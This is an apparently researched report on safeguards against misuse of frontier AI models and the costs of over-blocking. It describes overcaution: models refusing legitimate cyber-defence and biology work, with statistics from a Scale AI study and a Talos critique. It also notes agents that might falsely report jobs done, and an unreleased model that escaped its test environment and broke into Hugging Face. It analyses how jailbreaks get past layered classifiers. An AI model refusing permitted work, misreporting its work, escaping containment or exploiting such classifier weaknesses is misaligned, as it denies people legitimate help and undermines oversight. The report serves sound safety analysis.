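In the last row, a person willing to spend 24 weeks has 12 left after getting past the safeguards, which gives a 6% chance of success. Those who give up after 4 or 12 weeks get no use out of the assistant, so their chances stay at 0.4% and 1.2%. The average is 0.5 × 0.4% + 0.3 × 1.2% + 0.2 × 6%, or 1.76%. Multiplying by ten attempts and $1 billion gives $176 million.

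Seven hours is about one working day, and the row for that delay shows a loss of only about 2% of the assistant's uplift in this example. The delay occurs only once, because a universal jailbreak keeps working for the rest of the project. For the safeguards to delay a novice by 12 weeks, or 480 working hours, the novice would need nearly 70 times as long as the institute's experts took. That may well be realistic, and account bans would add to the delay, but the result depends heavily on how much longer novices take than experts, which an expert test doesn't measure.

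Clymer and colleagues avoid guessing this ratio by using testers who are, on average, more competent than the novices and have at least as many resources. This makes the testers' times a cautious estimate. But the estimate could be so cautious that safeguards which would defeat nearly every novice look almost worthless. Clymer and colleagues warn in general terms that overly conservative evaluations could end up "crying wolf" and burden companies needlessly.

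### Shared jailbreaks and the time to respond

A novice may not have to find a jailbreak, because many people try to break each new model for fun or research, and one of them could post a universal jailbreak that anyone can use. The delay would then drop from weeks to minutes, as it had for the first of the institute's two models.

The safety case deals with this by making the developer's response part of the argument. The developer tests the safeguards before release and keeps testing them afterwards. Its testers search the internet for new jailbreaks and may buy them on black markets, as a novice might. It also pays outsiders who report jailbreaks and updates its safeguards every 24 hours. If the estimated risk is heading above the threshold, the developer has one month to bring it down, if necessary by restricting access to the assistant. (The month is an arbitrary placeholder for however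 long a real company would need.)

In the example above, suppose the safeguards normally take a novice 12 weeks to bypass. A shared jailbreak would raise expected damage from $176 million a year to as much as $520 million a year, or by about $29 million for each month it kept working. The year's total would be about $205 million if the developer took one month to respond and about $348 million if it took six. With these numbers, responding five months sooner prevents twice as much damage as the assistant causes in a year with its safeguards intact.

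Clymer and colleagues ran a more detailed simulation in which the safeguards suddenly failed completely. Risk rose gradually because people still needed time to carry out their plans. It crossed the threshold after three months, so a developer that responded within one month would have been fast enough. That result depends on the example values they chose, and the simulation covers a single failure. If a new universal jailbreak leaked every few months, a developer could fix each one within a month and still spend much of the year exposed. In the example here, three leaks a year that each lasted a month would bring the total to about $262 million.

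Automation could make jailbreaks easier to find as well as to share. The UK AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists an automated technique from February 2026 that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

The argument works best for harms that take months of work and many requests. If a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, a one-month response time would be useless, and Clymer and colleagues leave that problem open. Writing a representative set of requests is also hard when many routes lead to the same kind of harm. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing tasks that are especially easy or close to legitimate work, reasoning that someone who can't get help with those won't get help with the rest. For malware, that could mean testing the requests that security professionals most need answered.

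They call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but they think it is generally better than having none. One uncertain parameter is the number of attempts each year. Large-scale attacks by novices are rare, so experts have little evidence for estimating this number, and doubling their estimate doubles the expected harm. The ratio of expected harm under two sets of safeguards is more reliable, because the number of attempts and the damage per success cancel out.

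Even a long delay may protect against a particular capability only temporarily. The cost of building a model of a given ability has historically fallen quickly, so someone will probably eventually release one without good safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable and widely used models can still create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders have a capability before most attackers do. In cybersecurity, for example, defenders could use that time to find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Such preparation would lower the damage D or the probability of success p(t) in the formula and, unlike a longer delay, would also help against people who never use the safeguarded model.

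## One model with two levels of safeguards: Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Comparisons of safeguards usually involve different models, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the safeguards. Anthropic made a cleaner comparison possible on 9 June 2026, when it released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone and had extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of vetted partners. Three days later, the US government restricted access to both, after researchers found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards.

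### Four layers around Fable 5

The partners belonged to Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026 to give people who defend critical software access to an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic did not release that model to the public because of its hacking abilities. With Fable 5, the company tried to offer everyone a similarly capable model by adding several safeguards.

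Both forms have the same safety training because they share the same weights (the internal parameters that training sets). On single requests in seven languages, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 gave harmless responses to 97.09% of harmful requests and Fable 5 to 96.94%, a difference within the margin of error. Both almost never refused harmless requests. Reviewers also noticed that Mythos 5 considered the whole conversation. When a simulated user asked for the parts of an online influence campaign one at a time, the model declined the later requests because of what the earlier ones already added up to. This helps against people who split a harmful task into smaller requests. But the model sometimes gave more technical detail than necessary at the start of a conversation, before the user's purpose was clear.

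Fable 5's new classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers, and work on rival frontier models. When a classifier blocks a request in Anthropic's apps, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user sees a notice. By default, developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get the reason for the block instead of an answer, but they can turn on the fallback to Opus 4.8.

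Access controls matter most for Mythos 5, where Anthropic has lifted the relevant classifiers and so relies on knowing who the users are. Fable 5 needs the classifiers because Anthropic does not vet its users in this way.

The last layer is monitoring after the fact. Anthropic keeps data from Fable 5 for 30 days to look for patterns of misuse, study jailbreaks and shut down attacks. Some business customers don't want a supplier to store their data at all, and Anthropic says the policy has real drawbacks. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic was introducing a system for businesses that it said would protect them as well as storing no data would, while still letting the company police malicious use.

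### What the classifiers withhold

The system card for the two models compares Mythos 5, tested without safeguards, with Opus 4.8 on several hacking tests. It gives no separate scores for Fable 5. The classifiers were triggered so consistently by these tests that Anthropic considers Fable 5's performance nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8, the model it falls back to.

| Test | Task | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
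|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproduce a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Crash fully patched software through a memory error | 80.0% | 61.5% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Go further and gain some control over what the software writes to memory | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| ExploitBench | Average share of the steps towards a full exploit | 78% | 40% |
| Firefox 147 | Build a working exploit from known crashes | 88.4% | 8.8% |

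Mythos 5 is slightly better than Opus 4.8 at finding flaws and far better at exploiting them. It did about 7% better on CyberGym and succeeded ten times as often on the Firefox test. So the classifiers mainly withhold the ability to turn a flaw into an attack, since a blocked user can still use Opus 4.8 to find flaws nearly as well.

Since both versions have the same weights, these differences come from the classifiers and the fallback, not from safety training. This comparison can't show how much the training contributes without a third version that lacks it. The nearly equal results on ordinary harmful requests are consistent with this explanation. Most of those requests concern subjects that the new classifiers don't cover, so both versions depend on the same training.

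Treating Fable 5's scores as those of Opus 4.8 is a reasonable approximation. On ExploitBench, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after an average of 27 of a possible 300 turns. Fable 5, the stronger model, handled the turns before the flag, so a misuser might get a useful start from it before Opus 4.8 takes over.

Also, nobody in these test runs tried to hide what they wanted. Anthropic measured resistance to deliberate attack separately, using an automated attacker that could take up to 400 turns and backtrack whenever a classifier blocked it. The attacker got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of a set of short hacking tasks, Opus 4.8 to complete 57%, and Fable 5 to complete 5%. The two Opus models were running their default safeguards, which are lighter than Fable 5's.

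People did somewhat better. In a public competition run with Gray Swan, participants made about 100,000 attempts against Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. They found no universal jailbreak, but they found two that each worked on only one task. Unlike real attackers, they couldn't automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after a block. The UK AI Security Institute's experts needed a few hours to get answers to single hacking questions, and about two more days to get the model to carry out some steps of longer attacks. By release, they had not reliably got it to complete a full long task, but they were still trying.

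Another tester, Trajectory Labs, spent five days adapting an approach that got the safeguarded Opus 4.8 to exploit a flaw in Firefox. This level of protection roughly matched Anthropic's prediction that the classifiers would withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. Anthropic planned to repair them quickly if anyone published a universal jailbreak.

### How the classifiers developed

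Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the method behind these classifiers. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content to allow and to block, mainly concerning chemical and biological weapons. They used a language model to turn the list into many example requests and answers in a wide range of styles and languages, then trained two classifiers on them. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. Because the examples are synthetic, the developer can respond to a new threat by changing the list and generating new examples.

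The classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. With them, the model refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary users' requests and took 23.7% more compute to run. An earlier prototype had resisted more than 3,000 hours of attacks by people looking for a universal jailbreak, but it blocked far too many harmless requests to be practical. When Anthropic invited the public to try to break the improved version, four people got through all eight levels of the challenge within days, at least one of them with a universal jailbreak.

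*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) addresses two weaknesses of that system. Checking the answer on its own can miss harm that is visible only alongside the question, so the new classifier checks the whole exchange. Running a large classifier on every exchange also takes a lot of compute, so the new system works in two stages. This used about 40 times less compute than running the large classifier on everything, and the system refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in more than 1,700 hours of attacks.

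Fable 5's cyber classifier works in the same two stages. A probe, a very small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic. It needs little extra computation because the model produces that activity anyway. A separate language model then examines only what the probe flags, and the system combines the two results to decide whether to block.

Requiring two stages to agree before blocking an exchange saves compute and blocks fewer harmless exchanges, but it doesn't make the classifier harder to evade. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probe flags 5% of harmless exchanges and the second stage wrongly confirms 1% of those. The system then blocks 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.05%, of harmless exchanges. If running the second stage on every exchange would add 25% to compute, running it on about 5% of them adds only about 1.25%. However, a harmful exchange gets through if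 either stage misses it. If the probe misses 2% of harmful exchanges and the second stage misses 3% of those it receives, the system misses 1 − 0.98 × 0.97, or about 4.9%.

### The arithmetic of layers

The calculation is different for layers that can each stop a request on their own, as refusal training and a classifier can. A harmful request then succeeds only if both fail. Suppose the model would answer 10% of hostile requests and the classifier misses 5% of them. If the failures are independent, the share that gets through is

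0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005

or 5 in every 1,000. Neither layer is very good, but together they stop 99.5% of hostile requests. This is the appeal of layered safeguards, also called defence in depth.

But failures of different safeguards often have a common cause. In general, the share that gets through is

P(model answers) × P(classifier misses, given that the model answers)

and the second probability may be much higher than 5%. A prompt that makes an attack look like routine maintenance could mislead both the model and the classifier. Fable 5's probe even relies on the model's own internal activity, so if the model treats a request as harmless, the probe could easily do the same.

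The table shows three possibilities for 1,000 hostile requests. In each, the model would answer 100 and the classifier misses 50.

| How the failures are related | Requests that get through |
|---|---|
| Independent | 5 |
| 20 requests defeat both layers, and the other failures are independent | About 22 |
| The model would answer every request the classifier misses | 50 |

In the middle row, apart from the 20 shared failures, the model answers 80 of the other 980 requests and the classifier misses 30. By chance, both layers fail on about 2.4 of those 980 (80 × 30 ÷ 980). The total of about 22.4 is more than four times what would be expected if the layers failed independently, even though neither layer fails more often on its own.

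Fixing the shared weakness therefore helps more than reducing the classifier's other misses. If the developer halves those 30 other misses, the total falls only from 22.4 to 21.2. If the developer instead finds the shared weakness and trains the classifier to catch the 20 requests affected by it, the total falls to 2.4. Repeated attempts also make shared failures more serious. With independent layers, someone making ten random tries would get through about 5% of the time, but someone who has found the shared weakness can use it every time.

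Layers that rely on different information are less likely to fail together. A classifier sees only one conversation, while monitoring can use several weeks of a customer's activity. Monitoring would therefore have a better chance of noticing a misuser who split an attack into harmless-looking pieces, although by then the model would already have given some help.

### The safety margin

A classifier that blocked only clearly harmful requests would miss some that look slightly less harmful than they are. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless as well, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), its main account of the safeguards and the suspension. It calls this band of requests the safety margin, and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

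A later post by Anthropic describes four classes of cybersecurity request:

| Class | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water supplies | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in), writing exploits | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other available tools can find | Allow many, but block a large share |
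| Benign | Debugging, installing security updates | Allow, apart from errors |

The safety margin consists mostly of low-risk dual-use requests, along with some benign ones. People notice when it blocks their work. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's early figure that at least 95% of Fable 5 sessions ran without any fallback, so up to one in twenty had at least one. If only one session in a thousand involved an attack, at least 49 of every 50 sessions with a fallback could belong to legitimate users. Such mistakes are less disruptive than outright refusals because the user still gets an answer from Opus 4.8.

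The margin also limits what a jailbreak achieves. Many jailbreaks are narrow and make a request look only slightly more innocent to the classifier. If the margin is wide, such a jailbreak may unblock only harmless requests near the edge of what is blocked, which Anthropic calls a minor jailbreak. Narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unblock a specific dangerous behaviour, and universal jailbreaks are more serious. A wide margin can make reports of successful jailbreaks more common without making the model more dangerous, because the classifier blocks more harmless behaviour that a jailbreak can unblock.

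### The suspension of June 2026

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards soon after its release. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of their report.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

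The directive cited national security, but according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the letter gave no specific details of the concern. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reports that officials feared people would jailbreak Fable 5 and gain abilities that Anthropic itself had described as very dangerous in the wrong hands. The Amazon report convinced them that such jailbreaks were close.

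That fear had some basis, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model. Only the safeguards kept the public from using its ability to build working Firefox exploits, which it did in 88.4% of trials. Researchers had bypassed part of those safeguards within three days, and the government had no agreed way to judge how much more the technique might bypass.

Anthropic complied with the order but objected the same day. It said it had seen evidence only of a narrow jailbreak that revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that this did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that if the government applied the same standard to every developer, none could release a new frontier model, because none can prevent every jailbreak. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases but wanted a transparent process set out in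 law.

The strongest evidence for Anthropic's position came from giving the same tasks to weaker models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities in the report. Every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but CyberScoop also considered the abilities described in the report unremarkable. On this evidence, the jailbreak provided very little uplift, at least with the code Amazon's researchers used. The tests are weaker evidence about harder targets, where Fable 5's underlying abilities would matter more.

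Anthropic also somewhat understated the failure in describing the incident. It said that the technique involved only routine defensive work, of the kind that falls within the safety margin. That is a fair description of finding vulnerabilities, but the company's own classification lists writing exploits among the high-risk uses that Fable 5 should block. The exploit was easy enough for a small model to write, so the harm was probably negligible, but the safeguards did fail to block something they were supposed to.

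The jailbreak is a weaker reason for suspending Mythos 5 than for suspending Fable 5, because Mythos 5 had no cyber classifiers to get past and its users had passed Anthropic's vetting. On 26 June, the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, says these organisations operate and defend critical infrastructure. Mythos 5 therefore came back before Fable 5, even though it had fewer safeguards, which makes sense if the government trusted these users more than it trusted the classifiers.

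Meanwhile, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier for Fable 5. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic says the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extraordinarily strong.

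The 99% figure applies to one known technique, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier would stop a new one. In the arithmetic above, blocking that technique is like repairing one shared weakness, which is valuable but leaves any others in place. Anthropic said the new classifier would also wrongly flag more requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked closely with Anthropic to analyse and approve the model. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Bove (2026) described the result as a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

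Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under George W. Bush, welcomed the outcome but criticised making policy through case-by-case deals. The government had set up voluntary testing through an executive order on 2 June and issued its directive only ten days later.

Anthropic has since narrowed what it blocks. Fable 5.1, released by September, has similar safeguards to Fable 5 but is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Anthropic made the same change for Claude Opus 5. The main behaviour in the Amazon report was finding vulnerabilities, so the later models allow much of what the new classifier had been trained to stop.

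### Scoring how bad a jailbreak is

The dispute was partly about whether one narrow jailbreak was serious, and developers and governments had no common way to decide. Anthropic is drafting a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational only) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

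A jailbreak gets a score on each of four axes, and the sum of the scores determines a provisional level. Reviewers may raise this level, for instance if the developer has no quick way to fix the problem, but they may not lower it. If a jailbreak scores zero on the first axis, capability gain, it is CJS-0 whatever it would have scored on the others.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021 and let attackers take over servers. The example covers two hypothetical cases, one where a jailbroken model finds the flaw then and one where it finds it now. The table's entries for breadth, ease and discoverability apply Anthropic's general rules because those scores depend on the jailbreak used.

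| Axis | What it measures | Log4Shell in December 2021 | Log4Shell today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Above zero, assuming no other tool could find the flaw | Zero, because every scanner detects it |
| Breadth | How many different targets or tasks it works on | Zero if it finds only this flaw, more if it finds others | Not needed |
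| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | High if one prompt is enough, low if it takes skill and many tries | Not needed |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Full score if public, zero if a trusted tester keeps it secret | Not needed |

The model does the same thing in both cases, but only the first gives attackers something they didn't already have. Refusal scores don't measure that difference. On this scale, the Amazon jailbreak would probably be CJS-0, since weaker models could do everything it made possible.

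Making capability gain decisive has drawbacks, though. The score depends on what testers ask the jailbroken model to do, so an easy target can make a powerful technique look harmless. It also depends on other companies' safeguards. If several developers' models already help with an attack, a jailbreak that unlocks the same help in another model adds little by this measure, even though the attack is just as damaging. Each developer could then cite the others as a reason not to fix its own model. Reviewers can raise a score when the rubric understates the risk, but the draft is still early and leaves much to their judgement.

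### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI also uses layered safeguards, but some apply long before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes keeping models in isolated computing environments during research, then testing and closely monitoring them when staff use them, and blocking misuse after public release. These layers are meant to guard against models that misbehave on their own as well as users who misuse them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) links the changes to a July incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, which showed that isolation alone couldn't contain highly capable models. OpenAI now monitors most uses of its models inside and outside the company, including all internal use of models with tools. Anthropic's two-form release addresses only the last stage, when people outside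 the company start using the model.

### Anthropic pauses new releases

Less than six months after launching Fable 5, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models. Chief executive Dario Amodei announced the decision in an essay on 30 November 2026 (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). According to Crossmap News' *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026), the pause lasts until the company has better systems for flagging harmful use.

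Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of a cyberattack or biological weapon depends heavily on which safeguards developers use and how they test them. Amodei still opposes stopping AI development altogether but thinks developers need to slow down enough to make these choices well. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company announced the pause as it faced growing criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been close allies.

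The pause suggests that Anthropic no longer expects filters like Fable 5's to be sufficient for its next models. As a model improves, each attack its classifier misses gives the attacker more, so a classifier with the same miss rate becomes less adequate. Widening the safety margin would catch some of those attacks but also send more legitimate work to a weaker model. Better filters could avoid that choice, and Anthropic has given itself some time to build them. It also delayed its next frontier model by six weeks. Amodei said the delay could be longer if progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

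## Security and biology work blocked by safeguards

Filters that block too much mostly affect people whose legitimate work looks like misuse, such as virologists and penetration testers. Some of them get a weaker model and others get a refusal, while people who intend misuse may go elsewhere.

### Why Fable 5 launched without biology

Before Fable 5, Anthropic's classifiers blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. When it launched the model in June 2026, Anthropic said it doubted this was still enough, because well-resourced groups might want help with very risky research and models had become better at real scientific tasks. In one test, Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. Researchers use this virus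 to deliver gene therapies, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

Biology requests are also hard to sort by purpose. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists can make only by growing the pathogen they want to protect against. Another example is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A state weapons programme could describe its work in much the same terms.

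Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked and sent to a weaker Claude model. It expected this to frustrate legitimate users, but the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while researchers refined the classifier. Users who wanted help with code or contracts got the model sooner, while the restrictions mostly affected biologists.

### Redrawing the classifier's rules

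Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution (its written rules) to describe harmless uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on it. Anthropic then retrained the classifier and checked that the new version still generally blocked harmful requests and dual-use research.

On 7 August, Anthropic announced that the new version had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. Users could now ask Fable 5 about lab results, symptoms and school biology, and health professionals could get more help with clinical tasks. The classifier still has a narrower safety margin.

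If the new classifier blocks everything it should, about six in seven of the old fallbacks were for requests that Anthropic now considers safe enough for Fable 5 to answer. But the 85% figure doesn't measure how many harmful requests the new version misses. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September, describes the reduction more narrowly, as applying to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine.

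After the August update, questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Claude Opus 5 instead of Fable 5, and Anthropic said that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Later that month, the company offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted places on a Claude plan, but according to Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists*, biologists and chemists on the plan would still be limited to Opus-class models. Anthropic had promoted Fable 5 partly for drug discovery, and pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that rerouting biology and chemistry questions quickly drew a backlash from AI researchers.

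How much these scientists lose depends on how good the fallback model is. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores on a test of designing new proteins that bind to a target, a common early step in drug development. Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. A researcher whom the classifier sends to Opus 5.5 would therefore lose little on this task, provided that Opus's own safeguards don't intervene. The same is true of a misuser, which weakens the case for the block. The gap between the models may be wider on other biology tasks, including the dangerous ones.

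### Refusals in a cyber defence competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias*, a 2026 paper by Campbell, Kale and colleagues at Scale AI, measured how often three models from 2024 refused legitimate security requests. It analysed 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every prompt came from someone doing authorised defensive work under time pressure. The paper counted flat refusals, deflections and answers too vague to act on as refusals.

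Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct 6.6%. The overall refusal rate was 12.2%, but it was much higher for some of the most important tasks, including making systems harder to attack (43.8%), analysing malware (34.3%) and assessing vulnerabilities (22.7%). The models never refused to help with log analysis, which shares little vocabulary with attacks.

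| Prompts | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| With words such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without such words | 11.2% |
| With a sign of authorization, such as "I'm on the blue team" | 21.8% |
| The same prompts, rewritten without that sign | 13.7% |
| With no sign of authorization to begin with | 11.6% |
| With both attack-related words and a sign of authorization | 50.0% |

Saying that the work was authorised seems to have made refusal more likely. The best evidence is the comparison of 21.8% with 13.7%, because it uses the same tasks before and after rewriting.

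The percentages make the evidence look stronger than it is. The published rates imply that only about 100 to 150 prompts contained a sign of authorization, so rewriting them prevented around ten refusals. The 50% in the last row is based on about ten prompts. The researchers also identified authorization by keywords, which included "competition" and "pentest". Mentioning a penetration test may itself make a model more likely to refuse, whether or not the user claims to have permission.

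The reported refusal rates may be too high. The researchers detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, which labelled 50% of a 200-answer sample as refusals, while people checking by hand labelled 35%. The models tested are also old. The recent Claude Haiku 5.5 helped with nearly all the permitted requests in Anthropic's own coding test, though those requests were not from a live competition.

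The models probably learned to refuse requests that resemble harmful ones in overall content, as defenders' questions often do. In the team's paper, a statistical model that used a numerical representation of the whole prompt predicted refusals fairly well, scoring 0.827 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model that used only whether the prompt contained attack-related words or signs of authorization scored 0.572. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, largely attributes the refusals to keyword matching, but these scores point to a broader cause, which removing a few alarming words from the training data would not fix.

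### Why a claim of authority can look like a warning

Campbell and colleagues suggest two explanations. A justification may signal that the request is sensitive, making the model more cautious. Models may also have learned to associate claims of authority with jailbreaks, since attackers often pretend to be security researchers. Neither explanation has been tested directly, but both make sense for a model that can't check who is typing.

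A claim of authority is evidence of good intent only if legitimate users make it more often than misusers do. In the competition, perhaps one prompt in twenty contained such a claim, and most defenders asked their question without one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of legitimate users and 30% of misusers claim authority. The claim then multiplies the odds of misuse by six, and a model is right to become more suspicious.

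But even if misusers are six times as common among users who claim authority, they can still be rare. If one in 1,000 users overall is a misuser, about six in 1,000 of those who claim authority are. The other 994 are telling the truth, so refusing everyone who claims authority would still be a bad policy for most requests.

Campbell found that models seemed somewhat more willing to help when a defender described damage that was already happening. This effect disappeared when the prompt also contained attack-related words or a claim of authority.

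### Many legitimate users for each misuser

The same arithmetic applies to classifiers. Let m be the share of users who are misusers, d the share of misusers that the classifier blocks, and f the share of legitimate users that it blocks by mistake. Then

legitimate users blocked per misuser blocked = f × (1 − m) ÷ (d × m)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100,000 people ask a model about security in a month and 100 of them are misusers. A classifier blocks 95% of the misusers and 2% of everyone else. That means it blocks 95 misusers and 1,998 legitimate users, or about 21 legitimate users for each misuser, even though it classifies about 98% of people correctly.

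The table varies the number of misusers. In the last column, the false-positive rate is 85% lower, the same percentage by which Anthropic reduced biology fallbacks.

| Misusers among 100,000 users | Misusers blocked | Legitimate users blocked per misuser, if f = 2% | The same, if f = 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 950 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 95 | 21 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 211 | 32 |

When misuse is rare, these ratios barely change if the classifier detects more misusers. Raising d to 100% would only reduce the 21 to 20. Nearly all the improvement has to come from lowering f, which is why Anthropic's rewriting of the rules for harmless requests matters so much.

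Making 21 wrongful blocks for each misuser blocked may still be worth accepting. If each wrongful block costs a legitimate user $100 of work, blocking one misuser costs about $2,100. That is worthwhile if one in 100,000 misusers would otherwise cause $1 billion of damage, since blocking a misuser then prevents $10,000 of damage on average. It is not worthwhile if the misuser wanted a clumsy phishing email, or if the misuser can get the same help from another model, in which case the block prevents almost nothing.

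Averages also hide how unevenly Fable 5's fallbacks are spread across its users. Someone planning a holiday may never trigger one, while a toxicologist could trigger one with every serious question.

### The Talos argument

In August 2026, a researcher at Talos, Cisco's security research group, argued that restrictions on AI models put defenders at a disadvantage (Bianco, 2026). The title, *The safety penalty*, refers to the time defenders lose when a model refuses legitimate security work. Many security teams can't afford to run leading models themselves, so they depend on cloud services whose rules they don't control, while attackers can choose models with few restrictions. According to Bianco, accepting the restrictions used to be a fair exchange because the leading cloud models were much better. But open-weight models have since closed most of the gap in reasoning, while the restrictions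 on cloud models have tightened.

Bianco's main example is from July 2026. An unreleased OpenAI model, running without its usual safeguards for a test, escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face asked its usual cloud model to help investigate, but it refused. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and the switch delayed its response.

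The incident is good evidence that refusals can delay defenders when they have little time. It is only one case, but the refusals in the Scale AI study make it less surprising. Hugging Face could also switch to an open-weight model more easily than most companies, since running such models is its business. A hospital's security team would have found this much harder.

The claimed disadvantage relative to attackers is less certain, because defenders can download the same models as attackers. If those models are about as good as the cloud ones, the restrictions mostly just require a security team to set one up in advance. If the cloud models are much better, the restrictions hinder defenders more, but they also deny attackers something valuable. Bianco's complaint that defenders put up with restrictions "without getting a capability edge in return" applies only in the first case, where defenders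 have the least reason to stay with a restricted model.

Bianco also reports that state-sponsored groups moved to models they host themselves after AI companies banned the groups. They had evidently preferred the companies' services until then, which suggests that the bans left them at least somewhat worse off.

How close open-weight models have come probably depends on the task. Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as the jailbroken Fable 5 in Amazon's report, which supports Bianco. But a model that reasons nearly as well as another may still be worse at attacks. Mythos 5's big lead over Opus 4.8 was in exploiting flaws, so restricting exploits could matter even when weaker models find flaws almost as well.

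The argument is strongest for defenders who can't easily switch models. Campbell and colleagues point out that organisations often require staff to use approved, safety-trained models. They expect the problem to grow as companies use AI agents for defence. A person can rephrase a question after a refusal, but an agent might fail silently and report the job as done. Agents' instructions also tend to include a statement that they have permission to analyse threats, and such statements were associated with more refusals in the study.

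### How developers respond

Anthropic's answer is to give defenders the results of its best models without direct access to them. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), published four days before Bianco's article, argues that the greatest risk comes from users who can steer a model themselves. A product that returns only a suggested patch or a security alert is much harder to misuse. The company put Mythos 5 into Claude Security, which scans a customer's code for flaws, and is working with security companies to build the model into their products. It also promised $35 million in credits to help secure open-source software.

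This should work well for finding and fixing flaws, where defenders know in advance what they want. It helps less with an unexpected intrusion, because an investigator who has just found a strange program on a server needs to ask follow-up questions, which a tool that only produces patches can't answer. Anthropic's partners also make tools for incident response, and how much those help will depend on what investigators can ask them.

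Anthropic also argues that limited access gives defenders a head start, similar to the UK AI Security Institute's "adaptation buffer". Defenders without access can share this advantage if Project Glasswing's members fix the software they depend on.

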